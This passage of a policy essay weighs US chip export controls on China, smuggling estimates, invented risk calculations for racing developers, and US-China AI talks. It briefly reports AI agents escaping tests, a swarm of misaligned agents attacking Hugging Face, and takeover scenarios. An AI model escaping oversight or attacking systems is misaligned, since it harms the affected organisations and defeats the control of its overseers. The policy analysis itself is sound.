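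Export law covers goods that leave the country or move between foreign buyers, so Congress or the states would have to use other means to restrain a careless developer at home, such as the Texas company. In the five added countries, however, BIS chose to treat American companies more leniently. It attached a reporting condition to that exemption and could have attached a safety condition too.

### The same applicants under an activity-based rule

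An activity-based rule could treat all three companies alike. A hypothetical version might forbid anyone from supplying chips for a training run above 10²⁶ operations until inspectors had confirmed that the developer had tested its previous model for dangerous abilities, could protect the new model's weights, and could shut down its agents.

The Hangzhou developer would get its chips. The Texas developer wouldn't, at least until it ran the missing tests and acted on its monitors' warnings. Whether the Singapore company got chips would depend on how its own laboratory operates, not on where its owner is based. All three would have a reason to take more care, which the present rules don't give them.

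The November rule has some features of an activity-based rule, including a threshold for computing power and an exemption for recommender systems, which BIS doesn't think pose the same threat. But these features matter only if the customer's nationality brings it under the rule, so a Texas company can rent a hundred times the threshold without triggering the rule.

BIS would have a strong objection to the invented rule, because the careful Hangzhou developer might build a well-aligned model and then hand it to the Chinese army, which is the kind of use BIS wants to prevent. The inspectors would have no reason to refuse the chips, since the model would be under control. A government worried about both dangers could apply both tests, in which case the Hangzhou company would fail the nationality test and the Texas company would fail the safety test.

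### Why use such a crude test?

Officials can check where a company has its headquarters far more easily than how much it does for safety. A rule based on what a company does is only as effective as the inspectors who check compliance, and China hasn't agreed to admit any.

BIS made a similar argument in 2022 about military use. Its older controls generally applied only when an American knew their work contributed to a forbidden purpose. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military industry, made that purpose harder to identify. BIS therefore began to require Americans to get a licence before helping China make the most advanced chips, even if they couldn't tell what the chips were for.

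This is a reasonable defence of a broad rule against military use, since the Chinese government can pressure any company in China. It is weaker as a defence of a safety rule, because having to help the army doesn't make a company's engineers careless.

A crude test also has to be hard to cheat, but companies can disguise who owns them. Johnson describes reports that Megaspeed, which he calls a Chinese company, made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. These allegations explain why BIS now requires exporters and data centres to check for indirect ownership.

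### Smuggled and rented chips

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on December 4 by SemiAnalysis, the research firm that counted Chinese companies' safety results, gives the largest recent estimate of evasion: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That would be about 1.5 million H100s at roughly one kilowatt each, or fewer of Nvidia's newer chips, which use more power.

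Trade statistics suggest that a lot of server equipment reaches China through other countries. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a server that went from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China would appear only in China's figures for trade between the two.

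Nanos and colleagues infer from prices what the equipment is. The servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so the researchers conclude that many of these contained advanced AI chips. They find at least $11 billion of this trade in public statistics for 2026.

They call the public figures "infallible", which is too strong. The customs category also covers ordinary servers, which China can legally buy, and an average price can't show how many of the servers held restricted chips. Some of the overall gap could also come from H200s that BIS had licensed, though its relaxed policy doesn't cover chips re-exported from Malaysia or Indonesia.

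The public figures also account for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. If each had eight chips and drew 14 kilowatts, they would use about 0.4 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the estimate. The rest would have to come from earlier years or other routes, and Nanos and colleagues think the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States. For that they rely heavily on private data, which SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the total. The trade figures are good evidence that many restricted chips reached China, but they give little support for a total close to 1.5 gigawatts.

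These import figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those chips stay outside China. Until November 2026, BIS's position was that renting them out was not an export. Morrison Foerster warns that the new rule makes "contestable" claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. The rented chips add to the computing power Chinese developers had access to, but counting all of it as smuggled would exaggerate how much law-breaking there was.

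The new rule seems to be having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But they point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. This doesn't count as an export because the chips never leave the country. Both the Hangzhou developer and a careless competitor across the street could train on the newest chips this way.

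## What does each answer imply for denying chips by nationality?

BIS doesn't test developers for safety, but its rules could still make a catastrophe less likely by keeping some developers from training frontier models. The rules could also increase the risk if they led the remaining developers to hurry. People who agree about how dangerous a Chinese developer is can therefore disagree about whether to sell it chips.

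### Two developers, one of them denied chips

Suppose countries A and B each have one developer trying to build a superintelligence. In this invented example, A's developer would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system, and B's would have a 20 per cent chance. B has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first. Suppose also that only the first system matters, because it either causes a catastrophe or stops anyone else from building another. The risk is then:

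(70% × 10%) + (30% × 20%) = 13%

If A denies B chips and this cuts B's chance of finishing first to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 11 per cent. But B's government might respond with more money and more secrecy, and A's developer might hurry to stay ahead. If that raised A's chance of failure to 13 per cent, the total risk would be 13.7 per cent, slightly higher than if A had sold the chips. The benefit disappears once A's chance of failure passes about 12.2 per cent. Such a small increase matters because A would now finish first nine times out of ten.

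A larger lead could instead lower the risk. If A's developer used the extra time to cut its chance of failure to 7 per cent, the risk would fall to 8.3 per cent.

The figures change if a failure by either developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If both build a system and their failures are independent, the risk is 28 per cent. If denial stops B permanently, only A's 10 per cent risk remains. If denial only delays B, the risk returns to 28 per cent unless somebody uses the delay to make one of the systems safer.

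| Effect of denial | Only the first system matters | Either failure is enough, B never builds | Either failure is enough, B builds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is as careful as before | 11% | 10% | 28% |
| A hurries | 13.7% | 13% | 30.4% |
| A uses the time for safety | 8.3% | 7% | 25.6% |
| No denial, for comparison | 13% | 28% (both build) | 28% |

Much of the disagreement about chip controls comes from people assuming different cells of this table. Anthropic expects a lead to relieve the pressure on American developers, as in the row where A uses the time for safety. People who fear a sharper race expect A to hurry. Those who compare chip controls to nuclear non-proliferation assume that any failure is enough to cause a catastrophe and that denial keeps B out. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that controls alone won't prevent China from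 developing advanced AI, which is closer to the last column.

### If every builder is equally dangerous

Someone who thinks the builder makes no difference would give A and B the same chance of failure, say 15 per cent. If only the first system matters, the risk is 15 per cent whoever wins, so making B less likely to win does not reduce that risk.

This alone doesn't make denial a bad policy. If either project's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, stopping B for good lowers the risk from about 28 to 15 per cent, because there is one fewer dangerous project. Denial might also slow the whole field, for instance if A had been hurrying because B was close behind. The extra time would help if researchers found better ways to align AI systems before any project finished. But denying chips to the follower doesn't directly delay the leader, so it is a weak way to slow AI development.

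The case for denial almost vanishes if failure is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. If each developer has a 95 per cent chance of failure, removing B would lower the risk only from 99.75 to 95 per cent. Their view supports a limit on everyone, such as the treaty MIRI proposes. They could accept a ban on chips for China as a small part of such a limit, but they would have no reason to exempt American companies.

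### If rivals are careless or hostile

The belief that rivals take less care supports denial only if denial makes a rival less capable without making it less careful. A developer short of chips might drop its safety research, or rely on copied models that it understands poorly. In the example where only the first system matters, B's chance of failure would have to double, from 20 to 40 per cent, to cancel the benefit of denial. But if B eventually builds its system and a failure by either developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, any loss of care adds to the total risk. Raising B's chance of failure from 20 to 30 per cent would raise the total risk from 28 to 37 per cent. There is still no published evidence that denial has made Chinese developers less careful.

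A policy based on how careful developers are would also have to restrict careless developers in the United States and allow chip sales to careful ones in China, which would give developers in both countries a reason to be more careful.

Fear of misuse supports denying chips by nationality much more directly, because the worry is about the government that can give the developer orders. But denial has to cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them. A government that wants AI to monitor millions of people or run thousands of hacking agents needs many chips long after training has finished.

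Delay also helps against misuse only if other countries use the time, for example to repair software that a hostile model could attack. Otherwise, the rival government will have the same opportunities a year later. A Chinese official who feared American misuse could apply the same reasoning to anything American developers need from China.

### If there are simply too many developers

A person who cares only about the number of frontier developers has no reason to prefer American ones and would remove whichever are easiest to remove. American export law makes foreign companies easy to target, but the same person should also welcome mergers or stricter licensing that left fewer American companies at the frontier.

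Denying chips by nationality may also remove the weaker Chinese developers and leave the strongest competing. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that China will respond to a shortage by pooling its chips so that at least one Chinese laboratory can keep up. In 2022 China launched a national network for combining computing power, and in 2023 it created a Communist Party commission to direct science and technology.

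### Has denial delayed China?

American controls have left China with far fewer advanced chips than it would otherwise have, but their effect on Chinese models is harder to see. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, and that the American chips would be more powerful on average. It considered these totals less important than whether China could give one laboratory enough chips. It thought China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

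CSIS expected the controls to have more effect later. If a frontier training run needs millions of chips by 2030, a mix of smuggled, deliberately weakened and domestically made chips will no longer be enough. This prediction depends on training runs continuing to grow.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) concludes that restrictions on chipmaking machines had a large effect. In 2019, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first machine for making the most advanced chips if the US had not pressured the Netherlands. But the assessment also concludes that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

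They seemed to have had more effect on how widely Chinese companies could offer AI. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it had too few chips for all its users. Outside China, AI Frontiers could find only one announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips, for 3,000 of them in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement. (The shortage may not be the whole story, since media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of the AI chips in China were idle.)

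This pattern should reassure people who fear mass surveillance or a large force of AI hackers, because both need many chips. It is less reassuring for people who fear loss of control, which a single very capable system could cause.

The hardware gap was still very large in November 2026. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on each building, worked out how much heat it could remove, and estimated the power available for chips. They then used sales figures to estimate which Huawei chips were inside.

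Cottier and Bye estimated that the Chinese site's capacity was equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed the one they measured, which they expect to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

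Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory. A longer report by Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as China could supply in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Denying chips can therefore limit China's supply substantially. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

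The United States leads China by much less in models than in chips. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the American lead in models at six to nine months, although the United States had about seven times as much computing power. Chip controls can't be credited with the whole lead, because American developers also have more revenue and can attract researchers from all over the world, including China. But without the controls China might have caught up or moved ahead, in which case they have delayed China more than the present lead suggests.

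### Better algorithms and scarce chips

Developers can also improve their models without more chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also revealed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier.

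The Inner Mongolian data centre could in principle do that much computing in about five weeks, assuming each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With the lowest number of chips in Epoch AI's range, it would take about 80 days. So China probably has enough chips in one place to repeat a training run of this size, if its developers know how.

It may be harder than this. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) report that developers often complain of crashes and poor documentation in the software for Huawei's chips. They conclude that China can train frontier models, but at a much higher cost. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) also points out that a statement about "most" Claude models leaves open the possibility that the strongest ones used more computing.

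Finding better algorithms takes chips too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Greenblatt in which:

software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

Labour here includes work by AI systems. If two countries had equal labour but one had nine times the research compute, its software would improve about 2.7 times as fast. Halving a developer's research compute would slow its progress by about 27 per cent. So denying chips can still slow a rival's algorithmic progress, but by a much smaller proportion than the share of chips it loses. A rival can also avoid many of the experiments by copying published methods.

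Some copied methods may be less useful to a developer with few chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

His figures are also a problem for rules based on activity. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. backslashN worries that developers could soon train dangerous models on clusters too small for an international agreement to monitor. A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but inspectors would also have to check many more harmless projects.

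### What are a few months worth?

A lead of a few months means a large difference in ability when AI is improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the "time horizon" of AI models, measured mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

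Suppose the leader's model has a time horizon of 24 hours. If both developers follow this trend, the follower's horizon will depend on the lead as follows:

| Lead | Leader's horizon as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 13.5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 7.6 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.2 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.4 hours |
| 24 months | 100 | 14 minutes |

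This helps explain why Anthropic wants to turn a lead of several months into one of 12 to 24 months. But a longer time horizon on tests doesn't guarantee a similar advantage in hacking, war or business. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

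*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on everyday work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Outside well-defined software tasks, a six-month lead may therefore be worth much less than the table suggests.

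METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before, so a lead of the same number of months now means a larger gap in capability. That makes the lead more valuable to an army, but it doesn't give the developer more time for safety work. A developer that can pause for only three months now has to make a more powerful system safe in that time. AI systems can help with this work if people can trust them.

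### Do leaders spend the time on safety?

American developers have spent some of their time on safety, as recent training delays at Anthropic and OpenAI show. But these delays are short compared with the six to nine months that Wang estimates, and nobody has shown that the chip controls made either delay possible.

There are also signs that the leaders would do more if they felt less pressure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute, and says it would expect its measurements to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), of the AI Futures Project, propose forcing such a shift by capping the share of compute that companies use to make their models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would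 delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think that even this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to agree on something more durable.

If a year of deliberate slowing is probably too little, a lead of several months can't make a superintelligence safe by itself, but it could make a slowdown easier to accept. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that a research lead of a few months matters less. If so, American companies could give up part of their lead in models and still have the compute to regain it. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also argues that the United States could slow down, but recommends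 that it secure Chinese restraint as well.

BIS's rules don't require American companies to use any of the time they gain for safety. A government that denies chips for safety reasons therefore needs a second policy at home, such as a limit on how fast developers can advance. In the example where only the first system matters, the risk was either 8.3 per cent or 13.7 per cent, depending on how A's developer used its lead.

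### The cases for tightening and loosening

Anthropic argues for tighter controls partly on safety grounds. It expects that a close race would make American and Chinese companies release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It wants Washington to cut off China's access to smuggled chips and foreign data centres, further restrict chipmaking equipment, and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. It cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

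The company has given two different accounts of how much chips contribute to AI progress. In its May 2026 paper, it says most performance gains have historically come from using more compute, while Kaplan wrote in December that algorithms have dominated in recent years. These accounts can both be true if they describe different periods. The company also argues in the May paper that clever algorithms don't make chips unimportant, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and so discover more improvements. Tadepalli's calculation supports this argument but suggests that the advantage is smaller than the gap in chips.

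The case for selling more chips has lost one of its main premises. In February 2026, the American think tank Brookings claimed in *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* that AI progress had reached a plateau, but METR's results from November show rapid improvement. Brookings accepted that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close and only the best American chips could produce it. The first condition now looks more plausible than it did in February, but Kaplan's figures make the second look less plausible.

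Its commercial argument doesn't depend on a plateau. If American companies can't sell their best chips in the world's largest chip market, Chinese manufacturers will have more customers and more money to improve their own chips. That could eventually weaken the controls, although Epoch AI's projections suggest this won't happen before 2028.

Chatham House objects to relying on chip controls alone because of smuggling, more efficient algorithms, and the advantage a country can gain by putting AI to use quickly even if its models aren't the best. It would keep the controls but add limits on large training runs, restrictions on how people use powerful models, and checks on who rents computing power. A rival would find it harder to get around all of these at once. The proposal also fits better with concern about careless developers at home, because a limit on training runs can apply to everyone.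 But it would need close cooperation between allies, and the training limits would have the same problem as any other rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### Who gains commercially?

American developers make money if Chinese competitors fall behind, which gives critics a reason to distrust their warnings. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that the big American companies are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Anthropic has an especially clear interest because the future it recommends is one where a few American companies dominate the world market.

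The other side has commercial interests too. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump in 2025 to let the company keep selling chips to China, and warned that it could lose $5.5 billion. Huang also said that China was "right behind us", which makes the controls look futile, but Blablová and Rahman's data didn't support his claim. The US government also has a financial reason to allow H200 sales, since it takes a share of the proceeds.

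For these reasons, Anthropic's and Nvidia's statements about each other's markets are weak evidence unless independent figures support them, though either company may still be right. Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese computing power are more useful because outsiders can check the satellite images and the calculations.

A company's support for a rule is also more convincing if the rule would hurt the company. Denying chips to China does Anthropic very little harm and could bring it customers. The federal law that Amodei wants, which would limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves, would restrict Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic could also benefit from that law, because its audits and tests would burden a small American competitor more than a company of Anthropic's size.

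## Can the United States deny China chips and also agree limits with it?

If a misaligned system would harm people in both countries, the American and Chinese governments each have a selfish reason to limit how fast anyone builds one, even if they don't trust each other. But if Washington keeps its chip controls, it will be asking Beijing to accept limits on AI while refusing to sell it the chips needed for AI. Amodei thinks the United States should try to both keep the controls and agree limits with China.

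### Amodei's three steps

In his plan for pacing AI, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and this had greatly sped up progress since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

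Amodei proposes three steps, which don't have to come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

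Under Amodei's AI slowdown plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also asks Washington in his essay not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That may reassure Americans, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that both countries would slow down and China would stay behind.

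### The reaction in Beijing and Washington

When a reporter asked about the essay two days after it appeared, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to hold back Chinese AI (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)).

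Neither response shows that Beijing thinks AI is safe. Castillo and Chan also mention a recent article in which the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The Chinese critics mainly attacked Amodei's motives, and his requests on chips made this easy.

President Trump disliked a different part of the plan. On September 13 he played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Within two days, Amodei had been accused of trying to hold China back and had failed to persuade Trump to support a slowdown.

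American critics also questioned his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that all three steps would benefit Anthropic. He is particularly doubtful about the evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf predicts that evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of its salaries will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

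This problem affects the third step as well as the first. Beijing would want proof that American companies had slowed down, and it is unlikely to accept the word of evaluators whose independence Americans themselves dispute.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Xi made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the official American fact sheet on the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its passage on AI along with the Chinese government's version. The two governments agreed to:

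- hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the American text calls "Super Intelligence"
- set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

In their texts, the United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026". Both called it the "next" exchange because officials had already discussed AI at trade talks just before the visit, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports.

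A channel for reporting incidents could help even governments that distrust each other. If a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, Washington might take this for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning from Beijing could help prevent retaliation. But the company would first have to notice the escape and tell its government. In July, OpenAI took days to notice how far its agents had got.

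The governments also left the details open. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

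### Has the dialogue met since?

Chinese negotiators said they had run out of time in September and planned to take up specific issues in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do about a government that failed to report one. It also calls for more countries to have a say.

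On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described similar aims. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a long list of them.

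On the same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for China and the United States to deal with AI's security risks together (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

The leaders have discussed AI again, but there appears to be no public report of a separate dialogue session in November. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as due that month. Abiri thinks the two sides should go on to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

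### Does denial make agreement harder?

Denying China chips can make it harder for Chinese officials to believe that an American proposal for limits is really about safety. The Cairo Review describes a common view in Washington that whoever first builds something like AGI will win the contest between the two countries. A Chinese official who thinks Americans believe this has reason to see a proposed limit as another attempt to win. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. It is not obvious that China would sign an agreement that protected that advantage.

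The dispute over chip controls can also dominate talks about AI's dangers. The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, failed. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Knight and Singer, attributes the failure to a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the dangers of AI, while China sent diplomats who cared more about foreign policy and chip controls.

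The opposing view is that Beijing won't accept a burdensome limit unless refusing would leave it worse off. On this view, the chip controls give the United States something to bargain with, and lifting them before reaching an agreement would give up that leverage.

The events of 2026 don't settle the argument. American chip controls had been in force for four years, and BIS's new rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing still agreed to the dialogue, the channel and the guardrails, and called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). Denying China chips clearly doesn't rule out talks. But none of these agreements requires China to train a smaller model or delay a release, so they are poor evidence of what it would accept in a more demanding deal. They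 also don't show that pressure works, since Washington had relaxed its rules on H200 chips earlier that year.

The disagreement over chips could still damage the talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls remained in dispute after the summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

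### Throttling as a threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal to pace AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place. The United States should therefore be ready to threaten to "throttle" China, most obviously by denying it chips, and use the threat to get a deal that binds both countries. Under the exchange in their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", the United States would give up throttling and China would agree to pace its AI development. The deal would also limit American companies, so China wouldn't be bound to come second.

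An example with invented numbers shows when this could work. Suppose Chinese leaders value four outcomes as follows, after allowing for the chance of a catastrophe:

| Outcome | Value to China if it thinks the danger is moderate | Value to China if it thinks the danger is grave |
|---|---|---|
| Race, with American chips | 50 | 30 |
| Race, without American chips | 30 | 10 |
| Both countries pace, and China gets chips | 45 | 45 |
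| Both countries pace, and China gets no chips | 25 | 25 |

The threat of denying chips can get China to agree to limits only if agreeing would end the denial. If China thinks the danger is moderate and can buy chips whether or not it agrees, it will race, because racing is worth 50 to it and pacing is worth 45. If the United States will sell chips only to a China that has agreed to pace, China should agree, because pacing with chips is worth 45 and racing without them is worth 30. But if the United States will deny the chips whatever China does, China will race, because racing without chips is worth 30 and pacing without them is worth 25.

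The second column is more hopeful. If Chinese leaders think racing is very dangerous, they should prefer pacing even without a threat, and even without getting any chips. Amodei's combination of pacing and permanent denial could succeed in this case. Evidence that persuaded Beijing of the danger might therefore do more for an agreement than tighter controls would. (The numbers leave out pride and domestic politics, either of which could make a government refuse a deal that it would benefit from.)

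Washington also has to be willing to lift its chip controls in exchange for limits. BIS justifies the controls by the danger of misuse, which a Chinese promise to train models more slowly wouldn't remove. An official who mainly fears loss of control can trade chips for such a promise more easily than one who denies them mainly to weaken the Chinese military. When the United States allowed H200 sales, it got no limit on Chinese AI in return.

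### Cooperation that leaves chips alone

Knight and Singer make a less ambitious proposal that doesn't require anyone to slow down or change the export rules. They argue that someone in any country could use a model to design a pathogen or attack a hospital network, so the United States and China each benefit if the other's models are harder to misuse. They compare this with the Cold War, when American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

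The two countries would share their methods for finding dangers and keep what they find to themselves.

| Subject | What the countries could share | What they should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | How to organise the testers and run the experiments | The specific tactics that work |
| Laboratory studies of biological risk | Security rules, and harmless experiments that can stand in for dangerous ones | How experts get help from the model, and dangerous biological knowledge |
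| Safeguards | Content filters and limits on use that sit outside the model | Methods that require access to the model's inner workings |

Knight and Singer want to keep these talks separate from the rest of US-China relations and to include researchers close to government but outside it. They also say China must invest more in testing, or it will have little to offer. They cite gene editing as a sign that Chinese rules can change. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, the government punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee.

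Cooperation on AI will be harder because China had its own reasons to punish He, whose experiment gave it no strategic advantage. The proposal also does more to address misuse than misalignment. Better tests may reveal that a model is dangerous, but each government could still let its developers continue. Still, this kind of cooperation is the easiest to combine with chip denial, and Bessent's aims for the dialogue are close to it.

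### A limit on everyone

At the other extreme, MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used about 15 times the upper limit and xAI's Grok 4 about 500 times, so the ban would stop frontier training in both countries. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify.

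The draft treaty would track chips regardless of who owns them. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility, and inspectors would also watch the factories that make AI chips. A hidden cluster just below that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. The treaty would deny chips to countries that refused to join, but a country could avoid this by accepting the same limits as everyone else.

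China might have the same objection to this treaty as to Amodei's plan. A freeze would leave American companies with somewhat better models and far more chips to run them on. China could ask for more chips as a condition of joining, and Washington would have less reason to refuse if inspectors could see how the chips were used. MIRI accepts that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests this hasn't changed.

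### What each side would give up

| Option | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | What somebody must check | What happens to chip denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The September agreement | Some secrecy about incidents | The same | Nothing so far | It continues |
| Knight and Singer | Some knowledge of how to test models | The same, plus money for better testing | Very little | It can continue |
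| Amodei | Some speed | Some speed, and probably its chance to catch up | Whether companies in both countries keep to the limits | It continues |
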